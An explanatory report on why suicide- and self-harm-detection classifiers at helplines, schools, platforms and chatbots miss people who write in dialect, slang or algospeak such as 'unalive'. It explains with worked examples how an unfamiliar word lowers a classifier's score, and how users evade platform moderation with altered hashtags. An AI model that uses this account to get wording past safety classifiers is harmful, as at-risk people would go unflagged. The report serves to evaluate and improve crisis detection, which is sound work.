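# How dialect, slang and coded language cause crisis-detection classifiers to miss people at risk

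## What crisis-detection classifiers do and how their misses are counted

A crisis-detection classifier is a program that scores a message or conversation for the risk of suicide or self-harm and flags it if the score reaches a set threshold. Depending on the operator, a flag can move someone up a helpline's queue, display a helpline's number, send an email to a parent or lead to a police visit. Developers build these programs from examples of how people write when they are in danger, but the examples may not include the wording of someone who uses a regional dialect, teenage slang or words coined to get past a platform's moderation. If that person is at risk but the score stays below the threshold, the classifier misses them, often without anyone finding out.

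### Where the classifiers run

Helplines use crisis-detection classifiers to sort queues. Crisis Text Line is an American helpline where trained volunteers answer by text message. People contacted it more than 1.5 million times in 2025, its busiest year so far, according to its *Annual Trends*. About a quarter of its conversations involve suicidal thoughts, according to the helpline in the first issue of *Interconnected*. Its software moves messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm to the top of the queue. People whose messages the software misses keep a place in the queue but wait longer.

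On social platforms, the flag can go to a third person. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes an Instagram feature that notifies supervising parents when a teenager makes several attempts in quick succession to look up suicide or self-harm. Meta launched the feature in four English-speaking countries and extended it worldwide in August 2026.

Companies sell schools software that reads what students write on school accounts and devices. The New West Record reported in 2025 that around 1,500 American school districts use one such product, Gaggle. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, says in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) that the purpose is to find early warning signs and step in before a problem reaches the police.

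AI chatbots are the newest setting for these classifiers. Anthropic runs one on conversations with its chatbot Claude, and when it flags a conversation, a banner points the user to helplines in their country. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide, so some people who are only writing a story see the banner. The Montreal AI institute Mila is building independent filters for chatbots, which University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* describes as going beyond keywords.

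### Recall, precision and the threshold

Recall and precision describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of real crisis messages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are real crises. The two can differ widely. In an invented but realistic example, 100 out of 100,000 messages come from people in a real crisis, and a classifier with a recall of 0.90 also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless messages. It flags 90 crisis messages and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is only about 0.08.

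| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real crisis (100) | 90 | 10 |
| No crisis (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

The classifier flags 1,089 messages, and 90 of them are real crises, so its precision is about 8%. Precision is this low because real crises are rare, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is half the rate in the example, and it would lower the same classifier's precision to about 4%.

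Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed people but add to the 999 false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

Overall recall can also hide who is being missed. Suppose ten of the 100 people in crisis write in a dialect, and the classifier flags only five of them. If it flags 85 of the other 90, its overall recall is still 0.90. Recall by group, computed separately for each dialect, age group or kind of wording, would be 0.50 for the dialect writers and 0.94 for everyone else. To compute either kind of recall, someone has to read messages that the classifier did not flag, whereas reviewers see false alarms when they check flagged messages.

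### Why operators favour recall, and who pays for it

Operators tend to set the threshold low because a missed crisis can end in a death, while a reviewer can often dismiss a false alarm in a minute. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives "to get useful recall", and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Meta accepts that its search alerts will sometimes reach parents who have no cause for concern. In July 2026 it began similar alerts for teenagers' chats with its assistant, Meta AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that a person reviews each flagged chat, and that Meta still alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta also recognizes that too many needless notifications would make all of them less useful.

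This reasoning is convincing where a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time or puts an unwanted banner on a screen. It gets weaker as the consequences for the person grow. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, Lurye reports. More than 200 came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". (Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity, so these figures don't measure its precision for suicide risk alone.) According to the company's description in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle's staff weed out false positives before a school sees anything. The district's officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

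In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation. Lurye does not report how many of those children were in real danger, so the 72 cannot all be counted as harm from false alarms. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told her that many children remember such an examination as traumatic, and a child who was never at risk goes through it needlessly. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a review by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), adds family conflict, stigma, loss of privacy and school discipline to the possible harms. The AI ethics researcher Benjamin Boudreaux told Newsday that extra alerts will not improve suicide prevention where a school has too few counsellors.

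An operator who finds that the classifier misses dialect speakers cannot fix this just by lowering the threshold for everyone. This would cause more false alarms across all users, and the missed messages may score so low that a modest reduction would still not flag them.

### Keyword lists, encoders and language models as judges

The oldest classifiers flag any message that contains a word or phrase on a list and ignore the rest. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at an American telehealth company that used a list as its first stage. In October 2022 patients sent their clinicians 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were crises, defined to include domestic violence and threats to others. About 6% of the messages the list flagged were real crises. A second stage scored those messages by logistic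 regression, a formula that adds up weights for features of the text and turns the sum into a probability. The team flagged every message with an estimated probability of 1% or more. Precision rose to 66%, with a recall of 0.975, and crisis specialists got to messages in about ten minutes, compared with an earlier average of over nine hours.

A message without a listed phrase never reaches the second stage, however alarming it is. Company staff also reviewed the messages that the system had not surfaced, so the researchers could examine what the list had filtered out. The list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". In their error analysis, Swaminathan and colleagues count four crisis messages that the list filtered out, but their table of messages shows 28, which would put the list's recall at 95% instead of 99%. Both figures come from adults writing fairly plain English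 to their own clinicians, which is about the easiest case for a phrase list.

The next classifiers used encoders, which are small language models, such as BERT, that turn a text into a row of numbers representing its meaning in context. Developers fine-tune an encoder on labelled examples so that it outputs a score. Phrases that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, so an encoder can flag a sentence that nobody put on a list if it resembles text it was trained on.

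In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for krisenchat, a German chat helpline for people up to age 25. They used 1,348 counselling sessions from the winter and spring of 2021–22, with users aged 14 and over, and kept 337 for testing. Three trained raters used a standard clinical scale to sort the sessions into not suicidal, suicidal thoughts, and a more advanced group with plans, intent or attempts. The classifier's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was pretrained on web text in 100 languages. It turns each message into 768 numbers, a second network processes these in message order, and a final layer gives a probability for each of the three groups.

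Their main result is an average AUC of 0.89 across the three groups. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen session from a group a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen session from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An older design based on fixed word meanings reached 0.77 on the same chats.

AUC describes ranking across all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many people a working system would miss. Recall was 0.65 for suicidal thoughts and 0.72 for the advanced group, but most of the errors were mix-ups between those two groups. The team reported that 1% of suicidal sessions were classified as not suicidal. The system may perform less well in daily use, because the team left out sessions that were too short to judge, and these are common in a real queue. They also duplicated sessions from the rarer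 groups in the test set to even out the numbers, so the precision of about 0.70 for the two suicidal groups would not carry over to a service with a different mix.

The choice of test messages can change an AUC substantially. The telehealth system scored 0.98 on live messages but only 0.82 on an older test set. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the harmless messages in the older set, many of which patients had sent in the week before a crisis and which were hard to distinguish from crisis messages. Another model could as easily score lower on live messages than on its test set. An operator can check this in advance with a silent test, which runs the model on new live data without acting on its output.

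In the third and newest design, the operator describes in writing what counts as risk, perhaps with a few examples, and a large language model judges whether a message fits. This report uses "reasoning-based detection" for cases where the model has to work out what a message means and compare it with a written policy. The design needs little or no labelled data, a large advantage where few labelled crisis chats exist. Early results were mixed. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had the model Mixtral rate 100 cases from the same German helpline. With examples in the prompt and its randomness turned off, it recognised only 31% of the cases that experts had put at the highest of four risk levels. In one case, its answer mentioned the patient's plan for suicide but concluded that there was no explicit sign of suicidal thoughts.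 Mixtral is a small model from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* reports that two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, did about as well as purpose-trained networks on 1,057 calls to a hotline in Hangzhou when given a few examples.

### Dialect, slang and algospeak

All three designs depend on people's language at least partly matching what the developers anticipated or what was in the model's training text. It can fail to match for different reasons, and how long a fix lasts depends on the reason.

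A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own words, idioms, spelling and grammar. People grow up with it and mostly use it just to talk. In Quebec French, someone who is *tanné* is fed up, while in France the word is more likely to suggest leather. Dialects change slowly, over decades, so a good collection of dialect messages should stay useful for years, but often nobody has made one. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its authors believe to be the first suicide-risk classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. They note that another helpline, Sahar, answers in both Hebrew and Arabic, but its published analysis covered only the Hebrew chats.

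Slang is informal vocabulary that marks membership of a group, here mostly of young people. Once parents and advertisers pick up a word, it no longer sets the group apart. Slang can turn over in a few years, sometimes in months. Li and colleagues warn that teenagers may express distress through slang, irony and memes that shift quickly between cultures and peer groups, so a high AUC on old data does not guarantee safe sorting in another service.

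Algospeak is wording that people change to avoid automated moderation while still being understood by other people. The best-known example is "unalive", for "kill" or "die". Its users share a platform more than an age or a region, and they are not necessarily hiding anything harmful. According to Meta, Instagram lets people write about their own struggles with suicide and self-harm, but it hides such posts from teenagers and blocks searches for terms clearly tied to the subject. People who want their posts to be read therefore have a reason to avoid those terms. Algospeak can change as fast as moderation does, and people may replace a newly blocked word within days.

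A single message can contain dialect, slang and coded language, and all three are subject to language drift, the change over time in the words people use or in what those words mean. When a new word such as "unalive" appears, a classifier may have no examples of it, but an operator can at least spot it by counting words that were absent from the training data. When an old word takes on a new meaning, that count may hardly change. "I'm dead" now often means that something was funny, and a classifier that learned the older sense will raise false alarms. If a harmless word comes to stand for suicide, a classifier that learned the harmless sense will miss people at risk who use it, and the operator won't find the word by looking for unfamiliar ones.

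## How unfamiliar wording lowers a classifier's score

Suppose someone sends "I want to unalive myself tonight" to a service whose classifier was built before "unalive" spread. A person who knows the word will treat the message as urgent. Whether the classifier flags it depends on how much of the score would have come from "kill", the word that "unalive" replaces, and on how the classifier handles words missing from its training examples.

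### From an unknown word to a missing flag

A keyword list that contains "kill myself" but not "unalive" will miss a message that uses only "unalive". Swaminathan and colleagues made their telehealth system's list of 275 words and phrases somewhat more flexible by reducing every word to its dictionary form before matching, so that "ran" and "runs" both counted as "run". This matches different forms of the same word, but it can't connect different words that mean the same thing. Lowering the threshold would not recover the missed messages, because the list filtered messages before the system scored them.

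If the message does reach the scoring stage, the loss is easier to follow in numbers. The weights below are invented, and a real classifier would have far more of them. "Kill" has a weight of 1.6, "myself" 1.2, "tonight" 0.4 and "want" 0.3, and every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in the message and a constant of −2.0, called the bias. It then turns the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

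score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For "I want to kill myself tonight", z is 0.3 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 2.0 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. Replacing "kill" with "unalive" lowers z to −0.1 and the score to 0.475.

| Message | z | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to kill myself tonight | 1.5 | 0.82 | flagged | flagged |
| I want to unalive myself tonight | −0.1 | 0.475 | missed | flagged |
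| I want to unalive myself | −0.5 | 0.378 | missed | missed |
| I want to cook for myself tonight | −0.1 | 0.475 | not flagged | false alarm |

A threshold of 0.38 catches the "unalive" message, which a threshold of 0.5 misses. But the message about cooking has the same score, because "cook" and "unalive" both have a weight of 0, so no threshold can separate the two. Without the word "tonight", the "unalive" message would score just below 0.38, and even the lower threshold would miss it.

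Real thresholds can be much lower than either of these. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and the group settled on 20. If the scores are accurate probabilities, flagging a message is then worthwhile whenever 20 times its probability of being a crisis exceeds its probability of being harmless, which means above 1/21, or about 0.048. The team ended up with 0.01 after minimising the cost on their own data. A threshold that low leaves plenty of room for a message to lose one strong word and still be flagged. Even so, 13 of the 17 misses in their error analysis had passed the phrase list and then scored under 0.01. (By the higher count in their table of messages, the list itself caused most of the misses.)

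They also looked at patients aged 18 to 21, partly because younger people may use more slang, and found a recall of 0.98, no lower than for patients overall. This is mildly reassuring, but it rests on about 40 crisis messages. The published figures also add up only if the team counted just the 525 of this age group's 5,579 messages that had passed the phrase list. If so, the recall leaves out any crisis messages the list missed because they used slang.

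An encoder classifier splits an unknown word into fragments that are in its vocabulary, rather than giving the word a weight of 0. A common way to build that vocabulary is to start with single characters, merge the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text, and repeat this until there are, say, 32,000 pieces. Frequent words end up as one piece and rare ones stay in several, so which words stay whole depends on whose writing the developers used. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, built vocabularies from Twitter, Wikipedia and medical abstracts. The Twitter vocabulary kept "lmao" whole, but the other two split it into "l", "ma" and "o".

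The encoder starts with a vector, or row of numbers, for each fragment. It learned that vector from all the words in which the fragment occurs, so the vector can be vague or misleading. BERT splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "hi" and "king", as Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) note in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*. Splitting "unalive" into "un" and "alive" would keep a good clue to its meaning, which a different split might lose. Garí Soler and colleagues compared the similarity of word vectors with a reference measure of similarity based on a dictionary-like database. For pairs of nouns with several senses each, both split by BERT, the correlation was 0.52 when the split left both words' roots intact and 0.38 when it did not.

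The final layer of an encoder classifier usually applies a formula much like the one above to the numbers in the vector instead of to words. If the vector for "unalive" is far from the one for "kill", the sum drops, the score falls below the threshold and nobody gets an alert.

How much unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy depends on which word the encoder fails to recognise. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested a BERT model that classified sentences as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in the most informative word of each sentence reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while a typo in the least informative word reduced it only to 91.7%. Algospeak is close to the worst case because people change the word that would trigger moderation.

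Dialect grammar seems to lower scores less than typos do. One of the BERT models that Wegmann and colleagues trained averaged 81.7 on four tests of meaning in standard English, 79.7 when software rewrote the sentences with dialect features, and 68.4 when it added typos. The rewriting mostly changed the grammar, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", so the result may not hold for a dialect with its own words for despair. Keeping slang words whole in the vocabulary did not help much by itself. The model with the Twitter vocabulary did about as well on these tests as the others, possibly because all of them were trained on the same mixed text. Besides being in the vocabulary, a word has to appear in the training text often enough for the model to learn what it means.

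### What an encoder can recover from context

An encoder processes a message in layers, and in each layer it updates every fragment's vector with information from the other fragments. The starting vector for "unalive" may capture its meaning poorly, but by the last layer it also reflects "want", "myself" and "tonight". Developers pretrain models like BERT to predict hidden words from the words around them, so the models learn which words tend to fit in a given gap.

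Garí Soler and colleagues found that, in most of their word groups, the vectors of split words started out worse than those of whole words but improved faster from layer to layer. Split words did much worse without context. For rare nouns with a single sense, the correlation for pairs of split words was 0.47 when BERT had ten example sentences for each word and 0.29 when it had only the words. For nouns with several senses, split words did about as well as whole ones. The test used dictionary words, though, and many new slang words give an encoder less information.

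In the invented example, suppose context makes up for half of the 1.6 that the message lost by not using the word "kill". The sum rises to 0.7 and the score to 0.67, which is high enough to flag the message at either threshold.

Context can't reveal an unfamiliar word's meaning if the rest of the message fits a harmless reading equally well. "I want to ___ myself tonight" could be about suicide, but the missing word could also be "enjoy" or "treat". A second sentence such as "nobody would miss me" would resolve the ambiguity, but many messages are only one sentence long.

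The surrounding words can also point to another subject. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained logistic classifiers on the vectors of four small language models. The best AUC was 0.97 on a collection of plainly worded posts but only 0.82 on one with more figurative language. The self-harm posts that the classifiers missed in the harder collection mostly used metaphors, referred to pop culture, or had to do with law or news, though some of the law and news posts may not have come from people at risk. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), an Arabic study of sexism detection, found that encoders missed sexist comments that contained no open insult. Encoders can use context, but these were trained on about 1,500 comments per dialect, which may be too few to teach a model much beyond obvious words.

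### Unknown words, changed meanings and wrong labels

A classifier can miss a person at risk because it doesn't know a word, because a familiar word has a local or new meaning, or because an annotator did not understand a message and labelled it safe. All three faults lead to a low score, so they look alike from outside, but an operator has to fix them in different ways.

A classifier can score a message too low because it lacks information about what a word means. In *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024), GPT-4 and several commercial systems translated 100 sentences that each contained a recent word or phrase, and got 34–47% of them right. Replacing the new word with an ordinary one that also fitted the sentence raised this to 67–73%. Current models recognize most of those words, but newer ones keep appearing. Once an operator has spotted such a word, the remedy is to collect examples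 of how people use it.

A classifier can misread a familiar word when its vector for that word represents a different sense from the one the writer intends. In Quebec, *tanné* can mean "fed up", but a classifier may score a teenager's use of it as if it referred to tanned leather. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022) gives the English example of "sick", which is negative when it describes a person but positive when it describes a piece of music.

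Zheng and colleagues compared completely new words with old words that had gained new meanings. The new words broke into the smallest fragments, averaging 2.4 characters, compared with 3.2 for the old words. Language models also assigned the new words lower probability in a sentence. But the models defined and translated the old words worst, often giving the most common meaning instead of the new one. Asked about an "angel shot", one model described a cocktail with whiskey and cream. The phrase is a way to tell a bartender that a customer is unsafe and needs help.

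In the logistic example, a word with an established harmless use could have a negative weight, which would give the message a lower score than a word absent from the training data would. If "unalive" had a weight of −0.8 instead of 0, the message would score 0.29 and stay below both thresholds.

Newer models are good at telling a term's senses apart if someone has already written down the new one. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, gave small language models a Reddit comment, the comments before it, a term and its definition from a glossary maintained by that community's moderators. The best model, Gemma-4-E4B, identified whether the writer meant the term in that sense with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93%. Its score was 84% when it had to find the relevant terms in the whole glossary itself. A crisis service is unlikely to have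 an entry for a new expression when the first person in danger uses it.

Annotators decide which training messages count as crises. If an annotator doesn't recognise a dialect phrase as despair and marks the message safe, the classifier learns to treat similar wording as safe. Collecting more messages and labelling them the same way reinforces the mistake. When test messages are also wrongly labelled safe, the classifier's misses on them are counted as correct answers.

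There isn't much direct evidence on how often this happens with suicide risk. The closest evidence is on emotions. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 12 people mark the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. Three of the annotators were African Americans who spoke the dialect. They marked more emotion than the other nine, including more sadness, except for disgust in the tweets with many dialect features. The better models mostly agreed more with the other nine.

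The researchers then scored the models on the dialect tweets using only the dialect speakers' labels. SpanEmo, a popular encoder for emotions, missed sadness about three times as often in those tweets as in the others, and three other models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. SpanEmo's average recall for all emotions was 0.79 for the dialect tweets and 0.82 overall, so the average barely showed the problem. The exact ratios are uncertain because at most two people labelled each dialect tweet, and their sharpest disagreements were mostly about sadness. Dorn and colleagues did not trace the models' errors back to the training labels, but the pattern is what one would expect if outsiders had done most of that labelling.

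A "safe" label may be especially unreliable in dialect. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) found that annotators agree less as Arabic text becomes more dialectal, and that the decline is most consistent for messages the majority gave a label such as "not offensive" or "not sarcastic". One possible explanation is that annotators can recognise an insult from a single familiar word but have to understand the whole message to be sure that it contains none. Similarly, annotators who understand only half of a message could recognise the word for suicide if it is in that half, but they couldn't rule out that the other half expresses suicidal thoughts.

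Researchers can reduce the problem by involving people who speak the way the writers do. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) studied tweets by young people in Chicago neighbourhoods with a lot of gang activity. One of its categories covered grief, sadness, loneliness and other distress. Young people from the area explained the slang and helped settle disagreements between annotators. Before that, the annotators had agreed less about distress than about aggression (0.83 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they needed more help with distress, the category most relevant to crisis detection.

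### How a shift in wording lowers overall recall

A classifier can get worse without anyone changing it. Overall recall is a weighted sum of recall by group:

R = Σ w_g R_g

R_g is the recall for group g, and w_g is that group's share of all real crisis messages, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.92 on familiar wording and 0.50 on new wording, and new wording makes up 10% of crisis messages. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.878. If the share of new wording rises to 30%, overall recall falls to 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.794, even though the model and both group recalls are unchanged. Researchers who have measured such decay over time also find cases in which recall within a group falls, which would lower overall recall further.

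When recall drops from 0.878 to 0.794, the classifier misses 206 of every 1,000 people in crisis instead of 122, an increase of more than two-thirds. People who use new wording account for 150 of the 206.

The operator may not notice the shift, because w_g is the share of all real crises, including those the classifier missed. New wording makes up only 6% of the crisis messages the classifier flags when its true share is 10%, and 19% when its true share is 30%. An operator who studies only flagged messages will therefore underestimate how common new wording is.

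Wrong labels can hide the decline completely. Suppose that annotators review a sample with 1,000 real crises after the shift, and that they label as safe 100 of the 150 messages in new wording that the classifier missed. Those 100 people are left out of the calculation, so the operator counts 794 flagged crises out of 900 and reports a recall of 0.882, slightly higher than before the shift. This example is invented, but it assumes only that annotators tend to mislabel the same messages the classifier misses. *What Majority Labels Hide* offers some support for that assumption, because the errors of every model it tested were concentrated on comments about which the annotators disagreed.

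### What a crisis text service's classifier missed in 2020–21

Few crisis services have published a close reading of the cases their classifier missed. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It used 5,992 conversations with people in Utah, Idaho and Nevada, held from June 2020 to April 2021 on SafeUT, an app for texting with crisis counsellors. The counsellors had rated 14.7% of these conversations above low risk, and the classifier had to reproduce that rating from the text.

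The team compared a model that weights words and word pairs with a classifier built on the encoder RoBERTa. They had pretrained RoBERTa further on 120,000 SafeUT conversations, so its training data already included much of the vocabulary of the service's users. The encoder classifier's recall was 0.62, against 0.40 for the word-weight model. Much of this gap probably comes from the models' different thresholds rather than from the encoder's use of context. The word-weight model flagged fewer conversations and had a higher precision, 0.76 against 0.60, and the AUCs were close, at 0.88 and 0.90. With a lower threshold, the word-weight model would have caught many more of the people it missed.

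Four reviewers then read the 32 higher-risk conversations that the best version of the encoder classifier had missed. Suicide came up in 24 of them, so most were not cases of hidden meaning. In 20 of the 32, the person's distress or risk had largely subsided by the end, in four it had eased somewhat, and in eight little had changed. The classifier averaged its vectors over the whole conversation, so a long, relaxed ending could dilute an alarming beginning. Counsellors, unlike the classifier, could also consider what they knew from the person's earlier contacts with the service.

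The reviewers also disagreed with the counsellors on 15 of the 32 conversations, which they considered lower risk, as the classifier had. Counsellors had rated about 88 conversations in the test set higher risk, so removing those 15 would raise recall from about 0.64 to 0.77. That correction is probably too generous, because the reviewers reread only the conversations on which classifier and counsellor disagreed. They might have found wrong ratings among the others too, including people at risk whom both had overlooked.

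Broadbent and colleagues did not record slang or dialect and had no demographic data, so nobody can calculate recall by group from their results. If unfamiliar wording contributed to any misses, it most likely did so in the eight missed conversations where the reviewers found no discussion of suicide. But reviewers who did not know a coded expression would also have put a conversation that used it in that group.

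## Coded words for suicide and self-harm on moderated platforms

Many of the coded words that reviewers might overlook began on social media, where people altered plain words that the platform had blocked or that they thought it would block. Researchers have followed this since Instagram's first hashtag bans in 2012. Their evidence on self-harm comes mostly from small samples of posts, interviews and one large survey. The largest counts and the most controlled experiment cover eating disorders, violence in films and false claims about COVID-19 instead.

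### Altered hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram stopped returning search results for some of the most common hashtags that promoted eating disorders. People could still put those tags on their posts, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Other tags stayed searchable behind a warning with links to help. Researchers at the university studied about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people mostly replaced the banned tags with respellings. The 17 tags that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning turned into hundreds of variants, an average of 40 each.

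Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, used the same collection to measure how much the spellings changed. They counted the fewest characters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original tag into the altered one. "#anarexia" is one change from "#anorexia", and "#anarexyia" is two. Altered tags became more common after the ban, especially those three or four changes from the original. The count doesn't reliably show how hard a tag was to read, though, since one of the most common tags at three changes only added the digits 123.

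Members used altered tags less the longer they had been posting. Many newcomers had probably never used the banned tags and learned the spelling that worked when they arrived. If the language of self-harm changes in the same way, the newest words will come largely from people who have only recently started writing about their distress, and an operator will have few of their older messages to learn from.

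The ban very likely caused much of this, because Stewart and colleagues also looked at Twitter over the same period and found rapid growth in altered spellings only on Instagram. The claim in Georgia Tech's headline, that the ban made matters worse, is less clear. Posts with altered tags got 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, but part of that gap may be due to who wrote them, because people who stayed in the community longer were also more likely to alter their tags. When Stewart and colleagues allowed for each member's usual popularity, posts with more heavily altered tags still got more likes.

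Georgia Tech reports that posts under altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating-disorder community. A detector that searched only for the original spellings would therefore have missed the posts where detection was most needed.

Self-harm tags changed in much the same way. The physician Megan Moreno told KNKX (2015), a radio station in Washington state, that people added an "m" to "#selfharm" after Instagram blocked it, then added another when Instagram blocked the new tag. Her team examined 201 posts from the second half of June 2014 and identified ten ambiguous tags for self-harm, according to the review *Social Media Use and Mental Health*. Some were misspellings, and others were ordinary words whose second meaning an outsider could not have guessed. Instagram showed a content warning for only about a third of the tags.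 Ten tags is a small sample, but it provides direct evidence that the warnings missed coded terms for self-harm. Search results for each tag then grew substantially over 150 days, according to another review, *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*.

BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags* found that Instagram offered support to users who searched for several of the coded tags, including one that is also a common first name. Liba Rubenstein, then a director at the blogging platform Tumblr, told BuzzFeed News that such a tag "can mean so many other things". Blocking it would also block unrelated posts about people with that name.

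There is little research on this subject. Jacobo Picardo, a doctoral student, reviewed a decade of work on suicide and self-harm posts on Instagram and found only ten studies published by the beginning of 2020, the University of Otago reports.

### "Unalive" and the creators who use it

By June 2022, three American researchers had compiled 70 examples of TikTok users' algospeak, including "unalive", from news articles and social media posts. They searched TikTok for each example, wrote to 198 creators whose videos contained one, and interviewed 19 of them. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old, lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

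None of the 19 creators made videos mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the researchers recruited nobody through the word "unalive". The creators' subjects included sex education, LGBTQ life, comedy and books. One comedian did talk about "unaliving" after noticing that TikTok restricted videos related to death. So the interviews are good evidence of why people with an audience alter their words, but they provide little evidence about someone in danger.

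The creators mostly believed they were getting round the moderation software's mistakes. In their experience, TikTok's software ignored context, removed videos at random, left real violations up and treated marginalised groups unfairly. One woman who taught about sexual assault said TikTok took down a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". The creators wanted their videos to get past the software while intended viewers could still find and understand them. Some copied words from other videos, and some invented their own.

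Many of them also said that TikTok's software gradually learned to recognize a coded word and began to restrict it, so they moved on to newer wording. The researchers saw signs of this when three of their 70 examples brought up no videos, only a reminder of the platform's rules or a crisis line number.

Many coded words are popular briefly and then fade, but some spread to other platforms or into offline speech, according to Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies algospeak. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), she said that people were still using "unalive" on TikTok and that a keyword search on Twitter easily turned it up.

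### How hiding plain words can hide people at risk

Smith reported in *TikTokers are using secret hashtags to discuss self-harm* that a 19-year-old from Essex had more than 13,400 followers in TikTok's self-harm recovery community but didn't tag her videos "#selfharm" or "#selfharmrecovery". Searches for either tag returned a support resource and no videos, according to Fabiani (2021) in *TikTok users are using secret hashtags to discuss self harm*.

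TikTok had a good reason to block tags about suicide and self-harm, since some posts under them could have harmed the people who found them. But the block also stopped people from using the tags to reach others in recovery. When creators switch to a coded tag, their followers search for it and newcomers copy it. Those searches bring up no support resource until someone at TikTok learns what the tag means. TikTok can then block the coded tag too, which gives people a reason to invent another.

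This feedback loop can also cause a crisis-detection classifier to miss people even if its operator never blocked anything, because the classifier was trained on plain words that some of the people at risk now habitually avoid. None of these researchers examined messages to a helpline or a chatbot, where people have no search block to get around, so it is unknown how often they keep the habit there.

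*Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) analysed posts from self-injury communities on TikTok. Many of the posts used metaphors or euphemisms, none carried TikTok's notice for sensitive content, and 82% of the titles did not mention mental illness. The researchers suggest that the indirect language may explain the missing notices. That is plausible, but the sample could include only posts that TikTok had left up, and some of them may not have needed a notice.

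For *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people in the spring of 2022, of whom 95% had a history of self-harm. They also interviewed 17 people, one of whom said that people use a code word for suicide so that a post escapes review and is then "freely accessible to anyone". This is one person's understanding of how moderation works.

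Several platforms tightened their rules on self-harm content in 2019, and only 9.9% of survey respondents said that this had changed what they posted. That low figure may not count against the loop. Three in five respondents were 16 or 17 when they answered, so they were about 13 to 15 when the rules came in. Like the newcomers on Instagram, many may have had no earlier habit to change and learned the words already in use. Others may never have posted about self-harm. The survey had no question about coded words, so it can't show how common they are.

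The survey does show that people have reasons to avoid plain words. About 21% of respondents said a platform had censored or removed a post of theirs about recovery, awareness or positive mental health. Of those who rated the experience, 87% called it harmful or extremely harmful. Someone who has lost a post like that may well choose different words next time.

People who search with coded words may also miss the offers of help that platforms attach to plain words. In the same survey, 78% had seen a message pointing to sources of help, and 34% had contacted one of the services. Respondents were mostly young women who had volunteered for the survey, and some might have contacted a service without the message, so its true effect is probably smaller. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested weakening the loop by leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the page that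 people reach.

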